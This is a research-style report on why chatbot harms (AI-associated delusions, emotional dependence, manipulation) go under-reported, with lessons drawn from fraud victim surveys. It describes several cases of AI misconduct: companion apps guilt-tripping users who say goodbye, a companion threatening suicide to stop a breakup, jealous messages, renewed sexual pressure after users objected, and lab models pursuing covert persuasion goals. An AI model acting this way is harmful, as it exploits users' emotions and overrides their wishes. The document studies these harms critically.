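# Measuring harms from conversational AI when those affected are reluctant to report them

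## Which harms are at issue and how they drop out of the record

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs that answer a user's messages in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, which is a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT take on almost any task, while companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI figures cited in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

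Some users develop delusions that a chatbot reinforces. Others come to depend on one emotionally, or act because it manipulated them. Nobody knows how many, largely because few report what happened. Researchers have looked for them through interviews, surveys, press reports, support groups, patient records and the stored text of conversations. People who study fraud victims or former cult members have long had the same problem of counting those who stay silent.

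### Three harms without an agreed test

An AI-associated delusion is a fixed false belief that arises or grows during chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. The press usually calls this "AI psychosis". Psychosis also covers hallucinations and disordered thinking, but the known cases are mostly delusions, as Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Echo Chamber of One*. Mills Rodrigo mentions a father of three who became convinced he had discovered a major threat to Canada's national security. Other users have believed they were having a spiritual awakening, that the chatbot was conscious, or that it loved them back.

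Emotional dependence is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls much the same thing "emotional reliance". In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chats, one participant described the sadness of "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". Whether that counts as dependence depends on the person's life outside the chat. Under the labelling rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with the chatbot Claude, affectionate language, very long sessions and a preference for AI don't count as dependence if the user still functions independently and has other people to turn to.

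Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's emotions or weaknesses rather than by giving reasons. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations across six companion apps, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye. In 37% of cases the app answered the goodbye with guilt, fear of missing out or a similar tactic. One of their examples is "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." Such a message may or may not leave the user worse off. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore separate harm in the process, the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, from harm in the outcome. They found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not reliably predict how often it changed people's minds, so counting manipulative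 messages does not show how many people were harmed.

None of the three has an agreed diagnostic test. Psychiatrists can diagnose a delusion, but they have no shared rule for when to call one AI-associated, and Au Yeung and colleagues consider a consensus definition necessary for finding cases. Existing definitions can be very broad. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) defined AI psychosis as the onset or worsening of adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged use. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that this would include a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps less, which is not psychosis.

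Researchers have several self-report scales for dependence. One in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, includes the item "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) adds a new scale. Such scales rank people by how strongly they agree with statements, which works only if respondents can see their own dependence and will admit to it.

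Manipulation is the hardest harm to identify. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had two researchers label 100 chatbot replies for manipulative tactics. Their agreement ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model doing the same task agreed with them barely more than chance.

Loose definitions make counts unreliable. In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues found estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users, partly because surveys defined that support differently. These estimates cover only use, which people can report far more easily than harm.

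### From a harm to a statistic

Epidemiologists have faced this problem with infectious disease. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, describe a pyramid with all infections at the base and officially reported cases at the tip. In their worked example, 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and the health service reports 55% of those. About 30% of infections are therefore reported, so each reported case represents roughly 3.4 infections.

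A chatbot harm has more steps to climb. The person has to recognise that something is wrong, link it to the chatbot and tell someone. That listener has to record it, and then somebody has to find the record and count it. The share of cases that reach a statistic is the product of five conditional probabilities (read the vertical bar as "given"):

recorded share = P(recognises) × P(links | recognises) × P(tells | links) × P(listener records | tells) × P(someone counts | recorded)

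Each probability applies only to the people who got through all the earlier steps. The numbers in the table below are invented to show the arithmetic for 1,000 cases.

| Step | Share that passes (invented) | Cases left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Person recognises the harm | 0.5 | 500 |
| Links it to the chatbot | 0.5 | 250 |
| Tells someone | 0.3 | 75 |
| Listener records it | 0.4 | 30 |
| Someone counts the record | 0.5 | 15 |

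The recorded share is 1.5%, so 1,000 cases would produce 15 records. No single step in the table is extreme, but the losses multiply. The result is also very sensitive to error. If every share were 0.1 higher, the same 1,000 cases would produce 43 records. Estimating the number of cases in a population from a database therefore requires a decent measurement of each step, which nobody has for chatbot harms.

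Surveys come closest to measuring the third step, telling someone, but they ask whether people disclosed their use of AI, rather than any harm from it. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63.3% had told nobody and 16.4% had told a trusted adult. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 35 of 42 student users who were or had been in therapy had not told their therapist. A Polish survey, *Generative AI use before medical visits*, found that 82.5% of people who consulted AI before a visit had not told a doctor, though it did not confirm that they then saw one.

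None of these figures can go straight into the formula, which uses the share of people who disclose a harm among those who have already recognised it and blamed the chatbot for it. These people might be more willing to talk than the average user because they are alarmed, or less willing because they are embarrassed.

### Where each harm tends to disappear

Manipulation usually drops out of the record at the first step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influence without the target's full awareness, and a person who is unaware has nothing to report. In a study by Smith and colleagues, 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim, and about half saw on-screen warnings about its tactics. The unwarned participants moved 15.3 points towards the hidden aim on a 100-point belief scale. They also agreed more strongly that the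 chatbot had good intentions, with an average score of 5.02, against 3.51 in the warned group. If asked that day whether a chatbot had manipulated them, many would presumably have sincerely said no.

People do notice clumsy manipulation. The first version of that chatbot was so blunt that interviewees saw through it, so the researchers had to make it subtler. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes made people more likely to perceive manipulation. Complaints will therefore over-represent crude attempts, and the most effective attempts will be reported least.

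People who depend on a chatbot can get past the first step and recognize that something is wrong, as the companion user who had "no one else" plainly did. Linking the problem to the chatbot is harder because the chatbot feels like relief. A lonely person who sees friends less and chats more can easily blame the loneliness. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of those who had sought a chatbot's advice called it at least somewhat helpful. Those who do make the link then have to admit it to another person, which companion users have told interviewers they are very reluctant to do.

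Delusions also drop out of the record at the first step, for a different reason, but other people can often see them. Mills Rodrigo describes a man who became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and began cutting off relatives. His nephew noticed, and later founded the Human Line Project, which collects such cases. Second-hand reports like this don't depend on the affected person's own judgement. Neither does searching stored chats with a classifier, a program that flags signs of harm, though it will flag some chats wrongly and miss some harms.

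### Three reasons for silence

People who stay silent do so for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Shame keeps some people from reporting harm they know happened. Anonymity helps, and so does indirect questioning, which uses survey designs that estimate how common a harm is in a group without revealing any one person's answer. If a doctor who knows a patient's name asks directly, the patient may just deny it.

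Loss of insight is the inability to recognise that one's own beliefs or state are disordered. Anonymity does not help, because someone without insight would honestly answer no to "have you had a delusion?" Psychiatry defines a delusion partly by its resistance to contrary evidence, so this difficulty is part of the condition. Evidence of the delusion therefore has to come from a relative, a clinician or the chat log.

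Other people would readily answer if asked. Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to raise chatbot use with every patient who has new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour, as they already do with drugs and alcohol. Shaddy Saba, a clinical social worker at New York University, told Mills Rodrigo that not asking is "flying blind". Patients seem willing, since 71.8% in the Polish survey thought doctors should ask about AI use before a visit.

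Cases of infectious disease go uncounted for much the same reasons. Stigma keeps some patients from the clinic, some carriers have no symptoms, and doctors do not send every sample for testing. A count of people who did not disclose something does not show why they did not disclose it. Thirty-five students had not told their therapists about their chatbot use, but that figure does not distinguish students who hid it from those whose therapists never brought it up.

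### What a count needs before it means anything

Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has a condition in a defined period. Mistakes about the denominator, the population being counted, are common and can be huge. In a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association (APA), 36% of psychologists said their patients were developing some dependency on a chatbot. That is a share of psychologists, not patients. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 psychologists see 40 patients each, and 36 of the psychologists have one dependent patient each. The prevalence among patients is then 36 in 4,000, or 0.9%.

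JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports 97 submissions from the society's members. A third of those who answered said they had encountered a patient whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced. The sample was self-selected, and members of a digital psychiatry society who volunteer for a survey on AI psychosis are unlikely to be typical clinicians. The number of cases is also uncertain, because the write-up describes the same answers as encounters with people using AI for mental health purposes.

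Ascertainment bias occurs when some cases are more likely than others to be noticed and recorded. Au Yeung and colleagues observe that dramatic cases reach journalists and medical journals more easily, and that the literature leans heavily towards rich, English-speaking countries. The bias changes the mix of recorded cases as well as the total. If there were 100 dramatic cases and 900 quiet ones, and 10% of the first group and 1% of the second were recorded, the record would hold 10 dramatic cases and 9 quiet ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that the typical victim ends up in hospital or in court.

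The same arithmetic makes any rise in reports hard to interpret. The number of records equals the number of users, times the share harmed, times the share recorded, so growth in any of the three will increase it. ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in late 2025 to over 900 million by mid-2026, which alone would raise reports by around an eighth. Media attention can raise them far more. Gibbons and colleagues expect a larger share of cases to be recorded in outbreak years, when media coverage is heavy. In the invented table, doubling the share who tell someone turns 15 records into 30 with no additional cases. Press coverage of "AI psychosis" also gives people a name for what happened to them, which helps them link it to the chatbot, though some will apply the name where it does not fit.

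### Counting and cause

An AI-associated delusion is one that arose or grew while someone was using a chatbot. Counting cases, however many, cannot show whether those people would have become ill anyway, because among hundreds of millions of users, some will develop psychosis in any given month whatever software they use. Distress may also precede chatbot use. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 27.7% of young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician had sought a chatbot's advice on it, compared with 19.2% of the whole sample.

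A single case seldom shows whether chatbot use caused the harm. The case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman whose delusions emerged during immersive chatbot use. She relapsed three months later, and any of three things could have contributed: she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily.

The chatbot's role also varies from case to case. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) distinguish four roles: a catalyst for new symptoms in a healthy person, an amplifier of an existing illness, a co-author of a harmful story, or the object of the delusion. A single total of cases combines all four. To isolate the chatbot's contribution, researchers would need to follow comparable people with and without heavy use. Au Yeung and colleagues note that data are missing on the many intensive users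 who come to no apparent harm. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that no causal relationship between chatbot use and psychiatric deterioration has been established.

Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation in experiments with 10,101 people, in which some talked to a model with a covert goal and others read static information cards. They found that the model could change beliefs and behaviour. However, the model was following instructions the researchers had written, and the results do not show how many people chatbots have manipulated outside the laboratory.

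## Companion users who hide their relationships with chatbots

Some people who have a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner hide the relationship from those closest to them. If the chatbot harms them, their friends and relatives are unlikely to realize that it is the cause. Several research teams interviewed companion users between late 2024 and mid-2026 and asked, among other things, how much other people knew about the relationship.

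### What they hide and from whom

For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romance with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. One man told them the worst part "is that you can't tell anyone", because people would say he was crazy. Another lied to his artist friends, who strongly oppose AI, and hated doing it because he was honest about everything else. But his family knew, and would tell him to use his companion app when he had an autistic meltdown.

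Older users also hide these relationships. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed a parent who had told their adult children and other relatives that the AI was for business. The parent saw nothing wrong with the relationship but thought the family might. Human partners were more likely to know. Five of the 13 interviewees said they had one, and only one of those five was keeping the chatbot secret from their partner.

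*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found users in China who hid their chatbot relationships from friends and family to avoid being called "delusional". The interviewers told participants that they used chatbots themselves. Several participants were relieved that they didn't have to defend their attachment, and said they would have kept their romantic and sexual experiences from a more sceptical interviewer.

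Companion users have reason to fear ridicule. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026), one participant recalls posting a screenshot of a chat with a companion. Strangers replied that the user was "psychotic" and needed a therapist, and the user deleted the post within two hours. The user also received death threats and rape threats. Eom and colleagues argue that such stigma cuts users off from outside views that could help them judge their situation. Users who have often heard "psychotic" as an insult may also mistake a friend's concern about a possible delusion for more ridicule.

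| Study | People interviewed | Where the researchers found them | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Hiniker | 16 young adults in 7 countries | Reddit, RedNote, Discord, and messages to people who had posted publicly | Friends; in one case, apparently everyone |
| Lee and colleagues | 13, mostly aged 35 to 44 | Companion groups on Reddit and Discord; TikTok | Adult children, other relatives, one spouse |
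| Pang and colleagues | 30, mostly young women | The Chinese platform rednote (RedNote) | Friends and family |
| Eom and colleagues | 20 long-term users | Eight Reddit communities | Varied; some chose carefully whom to tell |

### Manipulation by companions

The 16 young adults also appear in a second paper, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), which looked at the messages their chatbot companions had sent them. After the interview, 13 participants shared chats with the researchers. Twelve had a week to pick screenshots from old conversations to fit prompts, such as a bedtime conversation, and one shared the whole history.

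One woman's companion objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party. When she wanted to break up, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it wasn't a real person, but she is now scared to try another AI relationship. Another woman's companion acted jealous of her human boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend" when chatting with it. While she was visiting him, she got notifications asking why she was "with a person and not me right now".

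Two of the women described unwanted sexual pressure. One told her companion to stop, and it apologised, then started again. The other complained that hers turned "every topic into something sexual", even when she wanted to learn something. When she objected, it answered that their relationship had reached that stage. A participant in the study by Eom and colleagues had been using a companion to work through emotions when it began to bring up a sexual fetish. Nothing the user tried stopped it, and the user deleted the companion after two or three weeks.

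The suicide threat is clearly manipulation, since it uses fear and guilt and gives no reason to stay. Other messages are harder to classify. One companion kept asking a woman whether she really loved him, even though she repeatedly swore that she did. Chen and Hiniker see this as making users feel responsible for the chatbot, but the woman felt that "deep down he was really insecure". The interviewers asked about events, such as disagreements with the companion, so she could describe what happened without having to call it manipulation.

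It is also unclear how much of this the companies intend. Chen and Hiniker blame designs that benefit the product at the user's expense. In one case that fits this explanation well, a woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments, and she had to pay once she had used up her free messages winning him back. But one person's account can't show that the company planned this, and users write some of these characters themselves. Another user had based the companion that threatened suicide on a possessive character from a book. One woman interviewed by Pang and colleagues deliberately gave her chatbot the jealous, controlling personality of her ex-boyfriend. A simple count of jealous messages would mix these cases with ones where the product behaved that way unprompted.

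Some users did complain, but they said their complaints were not taken seriously. A participant told Eom and colleagues that when people raised problems on one company's forum, the lead developer suggested they must have prompted the behaviour themselves. The participant said the company also deleted negative posts. A Replika moderator suggested to another user that they had probably tried to get round the chatbot's safety rules.

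Chen and Hiniker warn that stigma may have biased both who took part and what they shared. Participants chose their own screenshots and could blur anything sensitive, so they could easily leave out an embarrassing sexual conversation, and the worst material may be missing. But people with a dramatic story may be more willing to volunteer, and a few participants had already posted about their experiences in public, so nobody knows which effect is larger.

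### What they tell the chatbot instead

People who hide a chatbot from their friends may also tell it things they hide from those friends. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 39% of Americans who use AI socially said they had told it things they would not tell other people. The survey, conducted on 18–22 May, defined social use broadly. The group makes up 27% of adult internet users and includes anyone who had used a chatbot for entertainment. One respondent described telling a chatbot about their depression: "I put on a fake smile so my friends and family don't worry." Others had told it about suicidal thoughts.

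Interviews in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) help to explain why. The study recruited 18 US adults through flyers, TikTok and professional and community networks. All used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight kept a diary for four weeks. One participant, who always felt judged when talking to a real person, said, "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot." Others didn't want to be the friend who is always complaining. The young man who could tell no one about his companion had once confided in a girlfriend, who told a friend, and soon his whole circle knew. He thought a big company would have no interest in his secrets.

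The conversation itself may therefore be the fullest record of a concealed harm. It preserves what the chatbot wrote, and it exists whether or not the user recognises a problem or is willing to tell anyone. It may also contain the user's own doubts. In the Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 20% said they had used AI to check whether their AI use was healthy or dependent, and some of them may never have raised the question with a doctor.

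Chats are still an unreliable guide to a person's life. One of the young women told her companion she was pregnant and acted out check-ups and shopping for baby clothes with it. Someone who read only the log could think the pregnancy was real. The woman with the "boy best friend" was hiding her real relationship from the chatbot. Users may also hold back because they fear that someone is monitoring them, and only 31% of those surveyed had a lot of trust or more that their chats were private. Logs will often omit the missed classes and neglected friends that distinguish emotional dependence from heavy use. Logs can also be lost. One participant lost access to a long conversation with her companion after an app update, and the company's support team had not restored it.

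### Does concealment mean that harm goes unreported?

Concealing a relationship with a chatbot makes under-reporting of harm more likely, most clearly for second-hand reports, though it doesn't mean there is harm to report. The family who believe the AI is for business might notice if their parent became withdrawn, but they would have no reason to suspect the chatbot. People who know about the relationship can make the link. One woman told Pang and colleagues that her partner, friends and therapist had all noticed a change for the worse since she began her AI relationships. The therapist had suggested chatting with AI, and later advised her not to rely on it so much.

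However, most of these users were not hiding the chatbot from everyone. The man who lied to his artist friends could have talked to his family or to the therapist he saw twice a week. A user has to tell only one person to disclose a harm, so someone who hides the chatbot from friends might still tell a doctor or a researcher about a harm.

A more serious problem is that many of the people who hide a companion believe it helps them. The man who could tell no one also said that "the relationship has been really good for me". With his companion's help he had become less anxious about exams, and he had stopped his medication and therapy. He sees that as a benefit, but a clinician might consider it a risk. Chen and Hiniker point out that a patient should usually make such a decision with the therapist. Most of their participants thought the relationship had been good for them overall. In the Elon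 survey, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after using AI, and 16% often or sometimes felt worse.

Contented users are ridiculed too, and may be just as reluctant as harmed users to talk about their companions. If so, concealment would lead to an undercount of harms without distorting the proportion of users who seem to be harmed. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 users who hide a companion, 200 of whom have been harmed.

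| Harmed users who speak up | Other users who speak up | Reports of harm | Other reports | Apparent share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 2.5% | 5% | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| 10% | 5% | 20 | 40 | 33% |

In all three rows, at least nine-tenths of the harm goes unreported. Only the first row gives the right proportion of harmed users, because it assumes that both groups are equally willing to talk. Harmed users might be less willing, since speaking up would seem to prove the critics right, or more willing once they have left the relationship and have nothing to protect. One participant who had ended his relationship told Chen and Hiniker that part of him wished it had never happened. No study has measured how willing either group is to talk, so knowing that users hide their relationships isn't enough to tell whether the available accounts overstate or understate how harmful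 companions are.

### Why these studies cannot give a rate

Four of the 16 young adults wondered or firmly believed that their companion could somehow reach them beyond the screen, in this life or after death. One thought he heard something while cycling home in tears, and stopped to look for his companion in the street. Chen and Hiniker call such beliefs surprisingly prevalent for so small a sample. But they did not assess anyone for delusions, and the cyclist later recognised that he had developed a fixation, so his idea was hardly a fixed belief. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of young people with AI partners, the 25% figure would have a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 52%.

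The samples were far from random. To confirm that applicants had an AI partner, Pang and colleagues required at least ten public posts or comments about the relationship, which excluded anyone who kept it secret online as well as offline. They contacted more than 200 bloggers and ended up with 30 participants. Two people dropped out when they learned that the researchers would record the interviews. Eom and colleagues say that samples recruited from companion communities probably under-represent people who had quit or suffered severe harm. Eom's and Lee's teams recruited from two of the same Reddit communities in the same autumn, so some people may be in both studies.

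Recruiting more widely attracts people who don't qualify for the study. Lee and colleagues also ran an online survey that offered a $4 gift certificate and drew 502 responses. After removing spam and answers that looked implausible, they kept 43. Interviewers can check a participant's story more thoroughly, but only if the person is willing to discuss it with a stranger. Someone who has told nobody about their relationship with a chatbot is unlikely to appear in any of these studies.

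## Fraud: comparing complaints with victim surveys

Fraud is easier to count than harms from chatbots because it usually involves a payment, which leaves a record whatever the victim says or believes. Researchers have compared complaints with surveys to find out how many victims never go to the authorities. They have also interviewed people whose names were already in case files, and found that many victims don't tell interviewers about the fraud either.

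### What complaints leave out

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, keeps a database of complaints from the public and from nearly 180 other sources. Americans reported losing a record $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), people aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024. The agency estimates that their total losses, including unreported ones, were between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. For all ages, the estimate is between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion.

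The adjustment relies on a study that matched customer records from nine FTC legal cases with the complaint database. The study found that 2.0% of affected customers had complained in cases with an average loss under $1,000, compared with 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss. Dividing reported losses by these rates gives an estimate of total losses, shown here for all ages.

| Size of loss | Reported, 2024 | High estimate | Low estimate |
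|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | ÷ 2.0% = $7.7 billion | ÷ 2.0% = $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | ÷ 6.7% = $11.8 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $176 billion | ÷ 100% = $11.8 billion |
| Total | $12.7 billion | about $196 billion | about $31 billion |

The whole gap between the two estimates comes from losses of $10,000 or more. Only 13% of the people who reported a loss had lost that much, but they accounted for 93% of the money. None of the nine cases had an average loss that large, so the study gives no reporting rate for these victims. The high estimate assumes that 6.7% of them complain, and the low estimate assumes that they all do. Neither assumption is very plausible. Some people who lose their savings surely tell no one, but they have more reason to complain than someone who has lost $50. *The Scope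 of the Problem* (Deevy and Beals, 2013) cites a Tennessee study in which victims who reported had lost about $668 more than those who did not.

Complaints are also a poor guide to change over time. Deevy and Beals show that fraud complaints in the FTC's database rose from 438,000 in 2005 to more than a million in 2011. The FTC surveyed the public in both years, and the share of adults who had experienced the frauds covered by both surveys fell from 10.7% to 9.2%. Complaints probably rose partly because the internet had made it easier to complain. Two economists later found that a more usable FTC reporting website substantially increased the number of reports.

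### Asking the public

Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales visit a sample of households and ask people aged 16 and over about crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they reported them. The Office for National Statistics estimates 4.5 million frauds from the survey for the year to June 2026. Over the same period, the national reporting service, Report Fraud, received 348,944 reports directly. That is about one report for every 13 frauds, but the two figures cover different populations because businesses can also report to the service, while the survey covers only private households.

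Asking victims whether they reported the fraud is better. In the year to March 2025, the latest for which this share is available, victims reported only one in eight frauds to the police or to Report Fraud's predecessor, Action Fraud, according to the news article *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*. One-eighth of 4.2 million is about 525,000, but Action Fraud recorded 299,046 offences that year. The police may not have passed some reports on to Action Fraud, and some respondents may have misremembered whom they told.

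Most of these victims probably had little to be ashamed of. In the ONS figures for the year to March 2025, the victim had no contact with the offender in 79% of frauds. Where victims lost money, 70% of the losses were under £250, and victims got all their money back in 70% of cases. They mentioned shame, embarrassment or self-blame in only 13% of incidents. Many presumably saw no point in reporting a fraud that their bank had already dealt with. In a 2012 American survey cited by Deevy and Beals, 40% of victims who had not gone to the authorities said they hadn't known where to turn, and 27% said they were embarrassed. The one-in-eight figure is therefore a bad guide to how often people report something humiliating.

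The survey can also miss victims. ONS warns that its interviews underestimate domestic violence because victims may not disclose it to an interviewer, so respondents answer separate questions on domestic abuse privately. The fraud questions have no private version. Someone too ashamed to tell either the authorities or the interviewer will be missing from both sets of figures, so comparing the two cannot show how many such people there are.

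### Interviewing known victims

A record check can measure how often victims stay silent in surveys. Researchers start with people whom case files identify as victims, ask them the usual survey questions, and count how many deny what happened. In the 1970s, researchers preparing the US national crime survey did this with names from police files. They found that victims remembered crimes best when interviewed within three months.

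In 2010, AARP, an American organisation for older people, surveyed by telephone 723 known fraud victims, whose names came from law enforcement lists, and 1,509 members of the general public. According to Deevy and Beals, 44.4% of the victims under 55 denied having lost money to fraud, as did 63.1% of those aged 55 and over. Among victims of lottery fraud, 70% denied it.

Survey estimates can be far off when many victims deny the fraud. Suppose 1,000 people have been defrauded and half of them deny it when surveyed. The survey will count 500 victims. If one in eight of those 500 went to the authorities, the survey will show a reporting rate of 12.5%. But if none of the victims who denied the fraud had reported it, the true rate is about 6%. Comparing surveys with complaints gives the 12.5% figure, and only a record check shows that the survey missed 500 victims.

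The denial rates are uncertain. Some victims were on the lists because they had complained, and they are presumably readier than most to admit a fraud, which would make the true denial rate higher. On the other hand, the lists covered only frauds known to law enforcement, and people may deny a fraud because they are ashamed, have forgotten it, or still think the investment was genuine.

In 2022, AARP tried a version that did not need police files. It re-surveyed 890 people who had earlier described spending money in situations that were scams, though the questionnaire had not called them scams. When asked directly, 81% said they had not lost money to a scam. They had been willing to describe what happened, so shame alone is unlikely to explain their answers. Many probably did not know they had been cheated, although AARP also suggests forgetting and embarrassment as possible reasons.

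Surveys can also count non-victims as victims. Deevy and Beals point out that most people in a random sample are not victims, so careless answers will add more false victims than they remove real ones. Suppose that 50 people in a sample of 1,000 are victims and half of them deny it, while 3% of the other 950 say yes by mistake. The survey will count 25 real victims and about 28 false ones. The total of 53 is close to the true figure of 50, but more than half of the people counted are not victims. Checking the answers of known victims against records cannot detect this error, because nobody in that group could wrongly say yes.

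### Romance fraud

A romance fraudster poses online as a lover and, once the victim is attached, invents reasons to need money. This is the closest parallel to a harmful chatbot companion, since the victim confides in and grows fond of someone who does not exist. Romance fraud is hard to count. It accounts for many of the reported losses above $100,000, and the FTC has no measured reporting rate for losses that large. In AARP's 2022 study, romance scams were among the five most common types for people who denied losing money to a scam, but not for people who admitted it.

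The evidence on shame mostly concerns fraud in general. PYMNTS's *Scam Victims Stay Silent but Banks Pay the Price* cites a survey in which a third of Americans agreed that if you fall victim to fraud, "a lot of that is on you". It also mentions a 2024 study that found self-blame was common among victims, one of whom recalled feeling "humiliation, embarrassment, stress, anger, sadness". Victims of romance fraud may also have to admit that they loved someone who didn't exist.

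Victims sometimes keep quiet because they don't want the fraud to end. In *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023), three former victims of mail fraud and two adult children of victims explained why people had kept sending money to fake lotteries and psychics. Some victims had told nobody because they were embarrassed. Others were waiting for the winnings to arrive, or did not want anyone to talk them out of it. One had suspected a fraud but enjoyed daydreaming about the prize too much to stop. A person who still believes an online lover is real has a similar motive for secrecy, and as far as they know there is no crime to report. However, five interviews about mail fraud cannot show how many romance victims remain attached to the false persona, or for how long.

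Langton and colleagues also surveyed people whose payments to scammers had been intercepted by postal inspectors. Some had received a letter explaining that they had answered a scam. When asked whether they had discussed the experience with anyone, 94 of the 134 who answered said they had not. The survey reached 4,081 addresses and got 933 replies, and long-term repeat victims were more likely to reply than new ones. The researchers think these victims were more willing to answer mail, and that this habit had also made them vulnerable to the scams.

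Relatives discover some of the losses that victims hide. In the interviews, one adult child learned of a parent's losses while planning the parent's estate, and another when taking over a parent's affairs under a power of attorney. The FTC says that someone else filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over. The median loss in those reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for the whole age group. Relatives may notice or report only the larger losses, in which case second-hand reports will overstate the typical loss.

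### Asking what happened

More people disclose a fraud when researchers ask about specific events than when they ask "have you been a victim of fraud?" In the 2012 survey, 4% of 2,364 American adults said yes when asked directly whether they had been victims. But when asked about particular kinds of offer, 11% reported losing money in one that was probably fraudulent. The FTC found something similar in 2003, when many people described a specific fraud after saying they had not experienced any. Its later questionnaires avoid the word "fraud". It counts anyone who paid for a government job that never materialised as a victim, whatever they think happened.

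Surveys of sexual violence provide stronger evidence, because researchers have tested different questions on comparable groups. In 1992, the US national crime survey tried a new script on half its sample, with explicit questions about forced or coerced sex. The estimated number of rapes and sexual assaults was 150% higher than with the old script. A later study of college women found that the rate of rape over three months was 0.16% with the new script and 1.7% with a much more detailed set of questions.

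How much fraud people report also depends on the rest of the questionnaire. Beals, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *How Does Survey Context Impact Self-reported Fraud Victimization?*, asked 3,000 American adults identical questions about fraud. Those who answered them in a questionnaire about crime reported significantly less fraud, perhaps because some people don't think of what happened to them as a crime. Beals (2014) notes in *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization* that a questionnaire about shopping made no difference. People may also not think of the fraud at all without a prompt. Basaran Sahin, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that few Americans mention common types of fraud unless someone names them.

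Event-based questions help most when a person has not recognised a harm. They are less useful against shame, since a victim who remembers the event can still deny it. Most of these comparisons changed both the label and the amount of detail, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from avoiding words like "victim". Deevy and Beals suggest telling respondents that very intelligent people fall for lottery schemes. They cite no test of this on fraud, though similar reassurance has made people more willing to admit not voting.

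A long list of events can also make a survey overcount victims. In a pilot survey by the FINRA Foundation, an American investor education charity, half of 2,000 adults reported at least one of seven broad categories of fraud. Surveys covered by Deevy and Beals had put the yearly rate between 4% and 16.5%. The comparison is rough because the pilot used a different definition and an online panel, but the choice of events has a large effect on the result.

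### What carries over to chatbots

Researchers could also compare surveys with complaints for chatbots, by asking users who describe a harm whether they reported it and checking the answers against complaints, including those the FTC receives about chatbots. They would have to recruit the sample independently of the complaints, because in a support group whose members had already reported their cases, almost everyone would appear to report. They would also need separate rates for mild and severe harms, or they would have the FTC's problem with large losses. A family may well report a psychotic episode that ended in hospital, but that does not show how often people report a dependence that ends a few friendships.

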